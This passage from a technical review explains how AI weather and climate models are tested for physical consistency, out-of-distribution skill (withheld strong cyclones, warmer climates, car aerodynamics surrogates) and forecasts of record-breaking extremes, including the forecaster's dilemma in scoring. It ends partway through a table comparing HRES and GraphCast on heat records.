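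A forecast that is better balanced than ERA5 is harder to interpret than one that is worse balanced. Warm air takes up more room than cold air, so the temperature of a layer determines its thickness. For the layer between about 1.5 and 5.5 kilometres up, an extra degree adds roughly 15 metres. At day ten, every AI model's forecasts matched this relationship more closely than ERA5 did, GraphCast's by the equivalent of about 2 metres. Kasteleyn and colleagues attribute this to smoothing, which leaves forecasts "artificially balanced". But they note that ERA5's mismatch comes mostly from interpolation and data assimilation, so a model that avoided those flaws would also look too well balanced.

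*Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) examines the balance between wind and pressure in AI weather models. GraphCast and Aurora were slightly closer to balance than the full-resolution ERA5 reanalysis at most heights, and a third model, ArchesWeather, was much closer. When the researchers smoothed ERA5 to each model's effective resolution, most of the differences disappeared. They also decoded the models' internal states partway through the calculation and found that large weather features were already near balance in the earliest layers, so the networks don't seem to add the balance as a late correction.

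### Tests of newer models and ensembles

*PhysMetrics.Weather* scored single forecasts from AI models dating from 2024 or earlier. Many newer systems produce ensembles, and their training encourages blurring much less. In *MAUSAM* (2025), a study of AI forecasts during the South Asian monsoon, Google DeepMind's ensemble model GenCast closely matched ERA5's energy at all scales, even ten days ahead. Aurora did well at first, but its forecasts distributed energy unrealistically after seven days.

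A forecast can contain the right amount of small-scale energy in the wrong form, though, so noise of the right strength can pass a test that measures only energy. *A spectral test of the butterfly effect and physical consistency* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) examined GenCast's forecasts over 2021 and found that, from the first step, their small-scale winds resembled random noise more than balanced weather. It found similar artefacts in ECMWF's AI ensemble. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, a post about the study, compares the texture to static on an old television screen.

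*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examines how kinetic energy moves between large and small features in weather forecasts. On large scales, air flows in roughly two dimensions, and theory predicts that energy passes on balance from smaller features to larger ones. The paper compares 50-member ensembles from GenCast, ECMWF's AIFS, Nvidia's FourCastNet 3 and NeuralGCM with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over five days. In the physics-based forecasts, small features lost energy over time, as expected. In GenCast and AIFS they gained energy, and in FourCastNet 3 they showed no consistent loss. NeuralGCM got the direction right but had too little energy in small features.

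Chen and colleagues suggest that GenCast and AIFS accumulate energy because both create their ensembles from noise that is unrelated from one point to the next. At least in AIFS, some of the added energy could also come from a mismatch between the starting data and the training data. Chen and colleagues started every AI model from ERA5, which is smoother than the operational analyses on which ECMWF partly trained AIFS, so AIFS may be adding back the missing texture. The study also used a single starting date, 26 June 2021, and version 1.0 of the AIFS ensemble, which ECMWF has since replaced. Kim and colleagues' year of forecasts makes it unlikely that the noise is peculiar to one date, but the newest version may not have the same fault.

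ECMWF's own researchers found milder problems in AIFS forecasts of two North Atlantic storms of 2025, Eowyn and Amy. *Assessing the physical realism of AI-based weather forecasts* (Karmouche, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIFS captured the storms' tracks and the broad shape of their fronts, but smoothed sharp gradients and underestimated the strongest winds. Training AIFS as an ensemble reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

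### When developers build the law in

Developers can also make a model obey a law. *WIND* (2026) describes two approaches. A soft constraint penalizes violations during training, so the model tends to obey the law but may still violate it. A hard constraint is a step in the network that adjusts the output until it satisfies the law exactly. Most AI weather models use neither for conservation laws.

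Physical constraints can improve forecasts. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that ruling out impossible outputs, such as negative rainfall, made AIFS more skilful and more realistic. In *Imposing the Fundamental Dynamical Constraint of Hydrostatic Balance*, Subramaniam, Durran and Pruitt (2025) imposed the link between temperature and thickness as either a hard or a soft constraint. The soft constraint reduced errors in many quantities, especially more than 7–10 days ahead.

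Once developers build a law into a model, that law can no longer serve as an independent test of the model. Suppose a model wrongly weakens a large area of high pressure over Siberia, and the global mass of air falls. A simple hard constraint could multiply the pressure everywhere by the same factor to restore the total. The mass error would then be exactly zero, but the Siberian high would still be too weak and the pressure everywhere else slightly too high. Passing the check would show only that the programmers had written the correction properly, which engineers call verification. To test the forecast itself, an evaluator has to use laws that the developers didn't impose.

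### Disturbing the starting state

Checkers can also use theory by changing a forecast's starting state and seeing how the model reacts. The real atmosphere never received the disturbance, so nobody can look up the right answer and the model can't have memorised it, but theory often predicts what should follow.

In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2023), Hakim and Masanam tested whether Pangu-Weather responds to disturbances in physically realistic ways. When they added steady heating to the model's tropical atmosphere, the winds formed the pattern that theory predicts and sent waves towards higher latitudes. A local disturbance over the North Pacific grew into a train of weather systems. When they started the model with winds and pressure out of balance, the flow adjusted towards balance. The development of an Atlantic hurricane depended on the strength of the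 initial vortex and on moisture. A model that had only stored typical sequences of weather maps would probably not have responded so realistically.

Selz and Craig reached a less favourable result in 2023, also with Pangu-Weather. They tested whether the model reproduces the butterfly effect, in which tiny disturbances grow very rapidly in storm clouds and eventually spoil even the largest features of a forecast. According to LMU Munich, where the study originated, the disturbances grew very slowly in the model, so it would greatly overestimate how far ahead the weather can be predicted.

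Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), extended the test to six AI models. They reduced the usual uncertainty in the starting state to a thousandth and ran five slightly different forecasts with each model. For comparison, they ran the physics-based model ICON on grids as fine as 2.5 kilometres. In ICON's most detailed runs, the spread between the forecasts, measured as energy, grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, starting at small scales in areas of rain. ICON's forecasts became useless by their chosen measure after 12 or 13 days, however small the initial disturbance.

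Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed none of these features. Their forecasts could reach ever further ahead as the starting state improved. GraphCast, GenCast, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM showed faster early error growth and signs of a limit, but that growth came from numerical noise, not rain. Much of the noise was rounding error on graphics processors, the chips that usually run these models. When Selz and Craig ran FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on ordinary processors, the fast growth disappeared. An evaluator who had checked only the growth rate would have wrongly concluded that both models contained the relevant physics.

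*An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (November 2026) tests how AI forecasting models link temperature and wind by inserting correct values of one into a forecast and measuring how far the other recovers. In one set of results, the recovery was 52% for Prithvi WxC, 46% for Aurora, 43% for FourCastNet's second version and 21% for GraphCast. Aurora was the most consistent across latitudes and terrain. These figures are upper bounds, because the inserted values were perfect, whereas real observations are sparse and noisy.

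### Obeying the known laws is not enough

A model that issued today's weather map as the forecast for each of the next ten days would be useless, but it would get excellent scores on most of the tests in *PhysMetrics.Weather*. It would conserve dry air exactly, its winds would be as well balanced as today's, and it would never lose detail.

Lassen, Thomson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity Through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations*, make the general argument. They distinguish physical consistency, which means satisfying known requirements, from dynamical fidelity, which means that the forecast evolves as the real system does. A complete list of physical requirements would pin down the correct dynamics, but evaluators can test only some of them, and only at the coarse intervals of the grid and time step. Many different dynamics will pass. Lassen and colleagues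 define a radius, the greatest distance between the true dynamics and any that satisfy every requirement tested:

R = largest value of ‖F′ − F‖ over all F′ that pass

F is the true rule by which the atmosphere changes, and F′ is a candidate for that rule. The copying model, which predicts no change, is the candidate F′ = 0. Adding a valid test can never make R larger, but R is not guaranteed to be small, however many tests a model has passed.

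One proposed test checks whether a forecast changes over time in a physically realistic way. Experts choose physically meaningful quantities, and a program searches ERA5 for relationships in which earlier values of some predict later values of others. The researchers fix these relationships before they look at any AI model, then check whether its forecasts preserve them. They applied the test to the high-altitude circulation around the Arctic and its response to waves rising from below. They chose 772 starting dates from winters since 1979, all with a near-average circulation, so that a model couldn't score well just by continuing an existing anomaly. The AI models Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FengWu each departed from ERA5's relationships in a different way, and ordinary measures of forecast error didn't reveal these differences.

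This test is more thorough than a mass budget, but unlike a conservation check, which needs only the forecast and the law, it needs a long, trustworthy record of how the system behaves.

### Whether a useful forecast needs all of the physics

Most of these faults have done no visible harm to everyday forecasts. Kasteleyn and colleagues compared Pangu-Weather's physical scores with its errors on each day of 2020. No physical measure accounted for more than 21% of the variation in error, and most accounted for less than 5%. They take this as evidence that their tests measure something new, but it also means a forecaster couldn't have used the violations to identify Pangu-Weather's bad days. Selz and Craig see no sign that the missing butterfly effect hurts operational forecasts, where the uncertainty in the starting state is about a thousand times larger than the disturbances they tested, though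 they say it might matter in rare situations, such as large thunderstorm outbreaks over North America.

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI models forecast well partly because they leave physics out. Their training data lack the smallest and fastest motions. The models learn the average effect of those motions on larger weather systems, without the errors that quickly arise from simulating them individually.

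The evidence comes partly from a toy system with 8 slow variables, which stand for large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones. A network given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, predicted them well but showed no butterfly effect. A network of the same design given all the variables, at the finest time step, behaved much more like the true system, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than the first network's.

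Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which has separate versions that step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. The 24-hour version was skilful for 9.3 days but had no butterfly effect. The 1-hour version showed something like a butterfly effect but was skilful for only 2.0 days. This evidence is weaker than that from the toy system, because the 1-hour version feeds its output back into itself 24 times as often, which gives errors more chances to build up. It also produced small-scale variations that ERA5 barely contains.

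Researchers have also trained neural networks to run the weather backwards. This should be almost impossible, because friction and mixing destroy information, and reversing them makes small errors grow rapidly. Yet a network trained on ERA5 "predicted" the past with skill for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for a network predicting the future. The backward network had learned a smoother atmosphere than the real one, in which less information is lost. It would fail a strict check against the second law of thermodynamics, which it apparently breaks, although the forward network makes good forecasts.

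Meteorologists have deliberately left physics out of their models before. Many physics-based models use equations that exclude sound waves, which take a lot of computation and hardly affect the weather. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite this precedent but point out that small, fast motions account for much of what matters in weather and climate. They suspect that missing these motions may contribute to AI models' trouble with unprecedented extremes, and they worry most about long climate simulations.

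Erfani (2026), in *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Weather Prediction*, distinguishes models that work inside a physical system and must respect its structure from models that treat the weather as a sequence of maps to continue. A good record against observations can justify using the second kind for next week's forecast despite its violations of physical laws. That justification weakens as the simulation gets longer. Pangu-Weather's loss of water vapour is tolerable over ten days, but at the same rate the atmosphere would be completely dry in about a year.

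## Testing outside the range of the training data

An AI model that leaves out some of the physics can still forecast next week's weather well, because next week will probably resemble something in its training data. To test how well it forecasts weather that doesn't, evaluators need cases from outside the training range, which are scarce and can't be obtained by splitting the data at random.

Evaluators can create test cases outside the range of the training data by deleting a whole class of events from that data and retraining the model. The deleted events really happened, so their outcomes are on record, but they are new to the retrained model.

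### A weather model that never saw a strong cyclone

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with the original version of FourCastNet, using ERA5 for 1979–2015 as training data. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. To turn strong cyclones into artificial gray swans, the researchers deleted every global snapshot in which the air pressure somewhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. In ERA5 this roughly corresponds to a cyclone of Category 3 or above. (The lower the pressure at its centre, the stronger the storm.)

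The deletion removed a quarter of the data, so a loss of skill might have come from having less training data. To rule this out, the researchers trained another version with a different quarter removed and every strong cyclone kept. For two further versions, they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin each. They trained each version five times from different random starting parameters, making 25 networks in all.

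The networks were tested on 20 storms from 2018–2023 that reached Category 5, defined here as a pressure in ERA5 below 970 hectopascals for at least 12 hours.

| Version | Missing from its training data | Intensity forecasts for Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Random | A quarter of the data, but no strong cyclones | About as good as the full version |
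| No strong cyclones | Strong cyclones everywhere | Far too weak |
| No Western Pacific | Strong cyclones in that basin | In that basin, between the full version and the one without strong cyclones |
| No North Atlantic | Strong cyclones in that basin | In that basin, between the full version and the one without strong cyclones |

The version trained without strong cyclones predicted the storms' tracks about as well as the full version. Large-scale winds steer cyclones, and those winds are common.

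The version trained without strong cyclones failed to forecast intensity. In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 140 kilometres per hour within 24 hours. The full and random versions predicted this about a day late, and almost all of their forecasts reached Category 5. The version without strong cyclones predicted that Lee would weaken and then slowly recover, and all 255 of its forecasts kept Lee's pressure above 980 hectopascals for five days.

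The other storms followed the same pattern. If a forecast started a day before the storm crossed the 988-hectopascal threshold, the predicted storm strengthened for about a day and then almost stopped intensifying. If the forecast started a day after, when the storm was already stronger than any tropical one in the training data, the model weakened it towards the range of that data. A few forecasts reached 970 hectopascals, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

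The usual checks would not have exposed this version's flaw. Its scores for global and tropical weather and its forecasts of Category 1 and 2 storms were similar to the full version's. Both versions also violated the balance between wind and pressure near the storm's centre about equally, so a test of physical consistency couldn't have told them apart. A forecaster would have seen a plausible moderate hurricane.

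Training on strong storms from another basin helped. Both versions that lacked strong storms from only one basin predicted that the unfamiliar storms there would intensify, many to pressures well below 970 hectopascals. The version trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones did about as well as the full version on 3 of the 13 storms in that basin.

Winter storms outside the tropics did not help, although they stayed in the training data and often had pressures just as low. They draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat that condensing water vapour releases. A region's first Category 5 storm may therefore be fairly similar to an AI model's training data if those data include such storms from other regions. A storm stronger than any on Earth since 1979 would be much harder to predict.

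### What one older model can show

The experiment shows that an AI weather model can have normal overall scores and still fail on storms stronger than any in its training data, though it can't show that all AI models do. Sun and colleagues expect newer models to fail in the same way, because these also learn by predicting the next state of the atmosphere from past examples. But newer models differ in ways that might change the result. Many train on proper scoring rules instead of squared error, and DeepMind's hurricane model also learns from best-track records of past storms.

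No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with a newer global forecasting model, and one likely reason is the amount of computing required. Each of the 25 networks took about a week to train on four graphics processors, for a total of about 700 processor-days, even though the researchers had chosen FourCastNet partly because it took relatively little computing to train.

*Intelligent Shanghai Typhoon Model (ISTM)* (2025) describes the closest thing to a repeat of the FourCastNet test, using a regional model that adds fine detail to coarser weather maps. A version trained without typhoons gave Typhoon Yagi a maximum wind of 26.7 metres per second, which is below typhoon strength. Some of that shortfall may come from smoothing, since the same type of network blurred winds over the ocean even in ordinary conditions. The model also doesn't forecast how a storm will develop, so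 the result only partly supports the FourCastNet finding.

Newer models forecast strong cyclones well when their training data include some. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes* examined three of them on 178 cyclones. The two that had operational versions improved on ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by a larger percentage near cyclones than over the whole globe. But neither these results nor the live hurricane scores from 2025 test what the FourCastNet experiment tested, because nobody withheld strong storms from those models' training data.

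### Moving a surrogate to another kind of car

Car designers use surrogates to predict how air presses on a vehicle's surface, which largely determines its drag. A surrogate learns from simulations of one type of car, but a manufacturer may want to use it for another. *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics* (Nerrise, Busch and colleagues, 2026) tested five surrogates trained on 436 simulations of a car with a separate boot on four other datasets.

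The new datasets cover production-style cars with several rear shapes, quarter-scale sport utility vehicles, and two kinds of simplified body that researchers use in place of real cars. They also differ from the original in how the simulations were made:

- The air speed is 38.9 metres per second in the original and between 1 and 50 in the others.
- The simulation grids range from about 15 million cells to more than 280 million.
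- Three of the four use a different simulation program or a different version of it.
- All four use a different turbulence model, although some are close relatives of the original.

The table gives pressure errors for one surrogate, Transolver. Each figure is the size of the error divided by the size of the correct pressure field, so predicting zero everywhere would score 1. Transolver scored 0.042 on held-out cars of the original type.

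| New dataset | No further training | Further training on 10 new simulations | Same network trained only on those 10 | Original cars, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production-style cars | 1.020 | 0.197 | 0.215 | 0.350 |
| Sport utility vehicles | 0.733 | 0.097 | 0.103 | 0.414 |
| Simplified bodies (Ahmed) | 1.041 | 0.165 | 0.136 | 0.272 |
| Simplified bodies (Windsor) | 0.794 | 0.255 | 0.427 | 0.333 |

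Without further training, the surrogate's errors were 17 to 25 times as large as on the original cars, and on two datasets it did worse than predicting zero everywhere. An engineer who knew only its score of 0.042 would have had no reason to expect errors this large.

Further training on ten new simulations greatly reduced the surrogates' errors, but most of the improvement came from the new data rather than from earlier training. Across the five surrogates, further training did better than starting from scratch on the same ten simulations in only 17 of 40 comparisons of pressure and surface friction. It also made the surrogates less accurate on the original cars, where Transolver's error rose at least sixfold.

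Nerrise and colleagues reduced this damage by mixing original simulations back into the further training. They favoured original cars whose shapes resembled the new ones, and ignored the original data whenever it would have worsened the surrogate's fit to the new data. After Transolver had adapted to production-style cars, its error on the original ones was 0.096 with this method, rather than the 0.350 measured without it, though this was still more than double the initial 0.042. Its error on the new cars stayed at 0.197.

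Unlike the cyclone experiment, which changed one thing and held the amount of data fixed, the car study changes shape, scale, speed and simulation method together, so its results don't show which of them caused the loss. Similarity of shape was a poor predictor of whether earlier training would help. The sport utility vehicles are closer in shape to the original cars than the simplified bodies are, but earlier training helped with them about as rarely. Differences between simulation programs can't explain all of the loss either, because Transolver's error was largest on the Ahmed bodies, which were simulated with the same program and version as the original cars.

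### Starting a forecast in another climate

The weather record contains no warmer world to hold out from training, but forecasters can start a model from a simulated one. In *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024) ran ten-day forecasts with early versions of ECMWF's AIFS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather from every day of 1955, 2023 and 2049. The starting states came from ERA5 for 1955, which was about 1.4 degrees colder than 2023, and from ECMWF's operational analysis for 2023. For 2049, they came from a physics-based simulation of a world about 1.5 degrees warmer than 2023. The team compared each forecast with the dataset it had started from.

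The typical error in near-surface temperature was about the same in 2049 as in 2023. Errors were larger in 1955, but ERA5 is also based on far fewer observations for that year, so the colder climate may not be the reason.

The forecasts of average temperature were less reassuring. For 2049, AIFS's global average fell by 0.04 degrees a day, or 0.4 degrees over ten days, which is about a quarter of the difference between the simulated 2049 and the real 2023. Pangu-Weather's fell by 0.07 degrees a day, but it also fell by 0.03 in the other two years, so only part of that drift was due to the warmer climate. For 1955, the AIFS and GraphCast averages rose by about 0.3 degrees over ten days.

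GraphCast's global average temperature stayed almost constant in 2049 only because cooling over land cancelled warming over the tropical oceans, so checking the global average alone would not have revealed either error.

The drift towards familiar temperatures resembles what FourCastNet did with storms that were too strong for it. Some of the drift occurred because the three models receive no information about sea ice. All three cooled the air over the Weddell Sea off Antarctica, where the simulation had lost much of its sea ice, to temperatures typical of an ice-covered sea.

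A drift in temperature, like Pangu-Weather's loss of water vapour, would matter much more if a model ran for decades. Multiplying the daily drift by the number of days could overestimate the total, because the drift might slow as the model approached the climate in its training data.

### Emulators that run for decades

A climate emulator is an AI model built for such long runs. Its users want to know how average conditions and the frequency of extremes would change if the oceans warmed or carbon dioxide increased, not what the weather will be on a particular day in 2060. A recent version of ACE2, an emulator from the Allen Institute for AI, can simulate about 775 years in a day on a single graphics processor, but nobody can wait long enough to check the results against the real climate.

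*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from observations. It compares eight emulators whose developers were to train them on ERA5 data up to 2014 and then simulate 1979–2024, leaving the last ten years as a held-out test. The emulators received the real sea temperatures and sea ice for each month and had to simulate the atmosphere above. These inputs contain much of the answer, because the temperature of the air just above the sea closely follows that of the water.

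Most of the emulators matched ERA5's average climate better than a conventional physics-based model did, but unlike that model, they had trained on ERA5. The emulators differed more in how well they captured the stronger warming of 2015–2024. DLESyM and the hybrid model NeuralGCM were among the better ones, though DLESyM had already trained on the first year and a half of the test period. ACE2.1, a version of ACE2 made for the comparison, was among those that predicted too little warming.

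The organisers also asked for simulations with every part of the ocean surface 2 or 4 degrees warmer. No observations exist to check these against, but physics-based models and theory both indicate that the air over land should warm more than the sea. NeuralGCM and DLESyM came fairly close to the physics-based model's response to 4 degrees of warming. Two emulators predicted that the land would warm, but not by more than the sea. ACE2.1 and two others predicted that the land would cool, which is physically implausible.

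DLESyM's success is weaker evidence than NeuralGCM's. DLESyM's input includes sea temperatures over the continents, filled in by interpolation, and the test raised those values by 4 degrees as well. They aren't meant to affect the network's output, but nothing prevents it, so some of the warming over land may have come directly from the input. NeuralGCM's physics solver may have helped it, though the comparison didn't isolate the solver's effect.

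### Right for the wrong reason

The comparison did not allow carbon dioxide as an input. Carbon dioxide rises so steadily that a model can use it to tell the date and learn when particular events, such as major El Niños, took place. An earlier ACE2 model that received carbon dioxide reproduced the historical warming, while ACE2.1 underestimated it even in the training period. Henn and colleagues think the missing input is probably the reason. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) also found that ACE2 models with access to carbon dioxide seem to rely on its steady rise more than on sea temperature. Masking inputs during training and removing the global average from the data improved results on unfamiliar climates.

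Carbon dioxide and sea temperature have risen together throughout the historical record, so a climate emulator can attribute the warming to the wrong one and still do well on any held-out decade. Only data in which the two change separately would reveal the mistake, and the historical record contains none.

Researchers can test an emulator's predictions outside the range of its training data by using a physics-based simulation in place of reality. Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) used this method, called a perfect-model test, in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*. They trained the emulator on some of the output of SHiELD, a development version of the US government's weather model. They then changed the conditions, ran both, and treated SHiELD's output as ground truth.

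Two earlier ACE2 models failed this test in different ways. One was trained on simulations of 1940–2020. When the researchers held carbon dioxide at its 1979 level but used the actual sea temperatures, the model predicted only about 0.3 degrees of warming from 1980 to 2020, clearly less than SHiELD did. With the sea 4 degrees warmer, it predicted cooling over land.

The other emulator had been trained on settled climates with one, two and four times the recent amount of carbon dioxide. When the researchers suddenly quadrupled the carbon dioxide, the emulator's lower atmosphere came to resemble the new settled climate within about 90 days, while SHiELD's had barely begun to warm. Rainfall also dropped by almost a millimetre a day, roughly ten times too much. Most of that drop came from a built-in correction that balances the global water budget. The air's moisture had risen sharply without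 a matching increase in evaporation, so the correction could conserve water only by cutting the rain.

Clark and colleagues fixed these faults with nine new five-year SHiELD simulations. In each, the sea warmed by a degree a year while carbon dioxide jumped every 30 days to a random level between a quarter of a central value and four times that value. A new emulator trained partly on these simulations reproduced SHiELD's response to a sea 4 degrees warmer with a typical error of 0.22 degrees. This emulator trained on 90 simulated years, fewer than either earlier model. An otherwise similar emulator trained without the new simulations did worse.

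The repair worked by training the emulator on new simulations that warm the sea by up to about 5 degrees at many levels of carbon dioxide, so the test's 4-degree warming now lies roughly within the training range. This is a sensible way to build a reliable emulator, but its success is not evidence that the emulator can extrapolate.

Long runs can also reveal faults that don't appear in short ones. The new emulator simulated 1,000 years in each of four climates. Three runs stayed stable, but in year 506 of the fourth, water in the stratosphere suddenly fell to almost nothing, and the air near the surface then warmed by 1.6 degrees in about eight years. The researchers don't yet know why.

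### Testing on a past climate

Past climates are another source of unfamiliar conditions. In *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, Subel and Zanna (2026) trained an ocean emulator on about 290 years of pre-industrial climate simulated by a physics-based model. They then gave it surface heat and wind from the same model's simulation of the climate 6,000 years ago, when the Earth's slightly different orbit changed the strength and timing of the seasons.

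In any region, at most 0.01% of the individual temperatures and salinities fell outside the training range, compared with up to 0.7% in a simulation where carbon dioxide had roughly doubled. The test therefore measures whether an emulator can handle a new pattern of values within that range, which is easier than handling values outside it.

In the upper 500 metres of the Pacific, the emulator's predicted changes in the seasonal cycle had a correlation of 0.87 with the simulation's, but they were only about two-thirds as strong. Two baselines that estimated the state of the ocean directly from surface conditions, with no memory of its earlier state, had correlations of 0.13 and 0.27, so the emulator must have learned something about how the ocean evolves. For changes in the underwater pattern of strong El Niños, the emulator's correlation was 0.89, but this is much weaker evidence of such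 learning because one of the baselines reached 0.88.

The emulator did not reproduce slow changes in the deep ocean. Its skill on the past climate also declined late in training, and the usual error measures did not reliably track that skill. Subel and Zanna reported results from before the decline. That is reasonable for a study of what emulators can learn, but someone simulating an unknown future would have no correct answer to check against and so couldn't tell when to stop training.

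### If the simulation is wrong

Most of these climate tests check predictions against the output of a simulation, and every simulation gets something wrong. How much those errors matter depends on the purpose of the test.

If the emulator is meant to be a fast copy of a physics-based model, passing the test shows only that it copies the model well, not that it is right about the real world. The same is true of engineering surrogates. For instance, the repaired ACE2's 0.22-degree error measures only how far its output is from SHiELD's, and Clark and colleagues acknowledge that their emulator inherits SHiELD's biases.

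Researchers can also use a simulation to test a training method that they intend to apply to real observations. *Capturing Unseen Spatial Heat Extremes Through Dependence-Aware Generative Modeling* (2025) trains a model on 36 years from a 1,000-year simulation, about as many as ERA5 offers, and tests whether it can generate heat extremes more severe than any in those years. The researchers compare the results with 660 other years of the simulation, more than any observational record could provide, and repeat the test with six different training periods. An event that happens once a century on average should occur six or seven times in 660 years, but most 36-year periods won't contain one.

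For this purpose, the simulation has to be about as difficult to learn from as the real climate, even if it gets the temperature of a particular city wrong. But it may well be easier. For example, in the SHiELD simulations with a simplified ocean, sea ice follows the same cycle every year, so an emulator can match them perfectly without learning how melting ice speeds up warming. A failure in a simplified simulation is therefore more informative than a pass, since a method that can't extrapolate there is unlikely to do so in reality.

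The simulation may also resemble the emulator's training data in ways that reality will not. For the first two days, AIFS made smaller errors in the simulated 2049 than in the real 2023. Rackow and colleagues suspect this happened because the simulation used a version of ECMWF's physics-based model, and AIFS had trained partly on analyses made with that model.

They recommend repeating the test with other climate models, which would help with both problems. If a method can learn equally well from the past of a simulated world that later warms by 2 degrees and from the past of one that later warms by 5, its success doesn't depend on either simulation being right. But climate models share many assumptions and could all leave out the same process. Only observations could reveal such an omission, and the decade Henn and colleagues held out was far closer to the training climate than a world with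 oceans 4 degrees warmer would be.

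## Scoring forecasts of record-breaking weather

Record-breaking weather is more extreme than anything in an AI model's training data for that place, and unlike a simulated future climate, it provides observations to score forecasts against. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on such records and found that they performed worse than a physics-based model. Four studies published between June and October 2026, one of them co-authored by Zhang, attribute much of this result to the scoring method.

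### The original finding

Zhang and colleagues looked up the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 for 1979–2017, for each calendar month in each land grid cell outside Antarctica. They counted any 2020 value beyond these extremes as a record, which gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Even the heat records make up fewer than one in a thousand of the temperatures checked, so they hardly affect an ordinary average score.

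The study compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, a single high-resolution run of ECMWF's physics-based model. All four give one value for each place and time instead of an ensemble. Over all days, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models predicted wind better. For record-breaking events alone, HRES had smaller errors for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, and the gap was widest in the shortest forecasts. The pattern was the same in 2018.

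The AI models also predicted too few records. When a record was broken, their forecasts fell short by an amount that grew almost in proportion to the margin, as if each model had a soft cap near the most extreme value in its training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI models essentially interpolate between past weather patterns, while physical equations still apply at temperatures nobody has recorded.

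### The forecaster's dilemma

Suppose that on certain summer days a town has a 10% chance of a high of 40 °C and a 90% chance of a high of 30 °C, and nobody can tell in advance which it will be. The mean is 31 °C. The table compares a forecaster who always predicts the mean with one who always predicts 40 °C.

| Forecast | Squared error on hot days | Squared error on other days | Average over all days |
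|---|---|---|---|
| Always 31 | 81 | 1 | 9 |
| Always 40 | 0 | 100 | 90 |

Checking forecasts only on hot days can favor a forecaster who consistently predicts temperatures that are too high, even if that forecaster's average error over all days is ten times as large. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) named this problem and demonstrated it in a simulation. Adding a constant 2.5 to an ideal forecast raised its average squared error from 0.67 to 6.96 over all outcomes, but lowered it from 2.12 to 1.61 on the highest 5%.

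After a disaster, people often judge forecasters only by whether they warned of it. Lerch and colleagues cite the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, which killed 309 people. An Italian court convicted six scientists of involuntary manslaughter after prosecutors accused them of failing to warn the public, though the Supreme Court later acquitted them. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that if nobody examines forecasts until a crisis happens, forecasters have an incentive to exaggerate the risk of one, because they aren't penalized for false alarms.

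Zhang and colleagues' main test also selects cases by outcome. Training on squared error pushes AI models that give a single value towards forecasting the mean, which here is 31, well below the record of 38. HRES calculates one possible course of the weather, in which the town may well reach 40.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the record* that the dilemma can also produce a shortfall that grows with the record margin. If the correct mean for some kind of day is 35 degrees, a model that predicts 35 is 2 degrees too low when the temperature reaches 37 and 4 degrees too low when it reaches 39. An ideal mean forecast would therefore show much the same pattern as a capped model, so the pattern alone is not evidence of a cap.

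But HRES can't have scored better on record days only by predicting extremes as often as they occur. Suppose a tenth of days reach 40 degrees and the rest reach 30. A forecaster who predicts 40 on a random tenth of days and 30 on the rest has an average squared error of 90 on the hot days, which is worse than the 81 from always predicting 31. To do better, HRES must have predicted extremes too often or been fairly good at predicting them on the right days.

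### Scoring the same forecasts in different ways

In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined both possibilities. They compared HRES with versions of Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora that started from the same ECMWF analyses, and scored all four against those analyses. The test covered forecasts one to ten days ahead from 708 starting times in 2022. They again defined records using ERA5 for 1979–2017.

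The first score was the outcome-weighted squared error, which averages the error over only the cases where a record occurred. HRES generally had the lowest error for heat, cold and wind, as in the earlier study.

They then used the threshold-weighted squared error, which includes every case but ignores differences between values that fall short of the record. Let x be the amount by which the forecast exceeds the record and y the amount by which the outcome does, with negative values for anything below it. The penalty is:

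- (x − y)² for a hit, when both exceed the record
- y² for a miss, when only the outcome does
- x² − 2xy for a false alarm, when only the forecast does
- 0 when neither does

If the record is 38 degrees, forecasting 36 when the temperature reaches 40 is a miss with a penalty of 4, while forecasting 40 when it reaches only 36 is a false alarm with a penalty of 12, although both forecasts are off by 4 degrees. In the town with the uncertain summer days, always predicting 31 has an average penalty of 0.4, compared with 32.4 for always predicting 40.

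On this score, HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times, and Aurora was generally best. The table, which combines all lead times, shows why for heat records.

| Model | Records missed | Predicted records that didn't occur | Records predicted for each one that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
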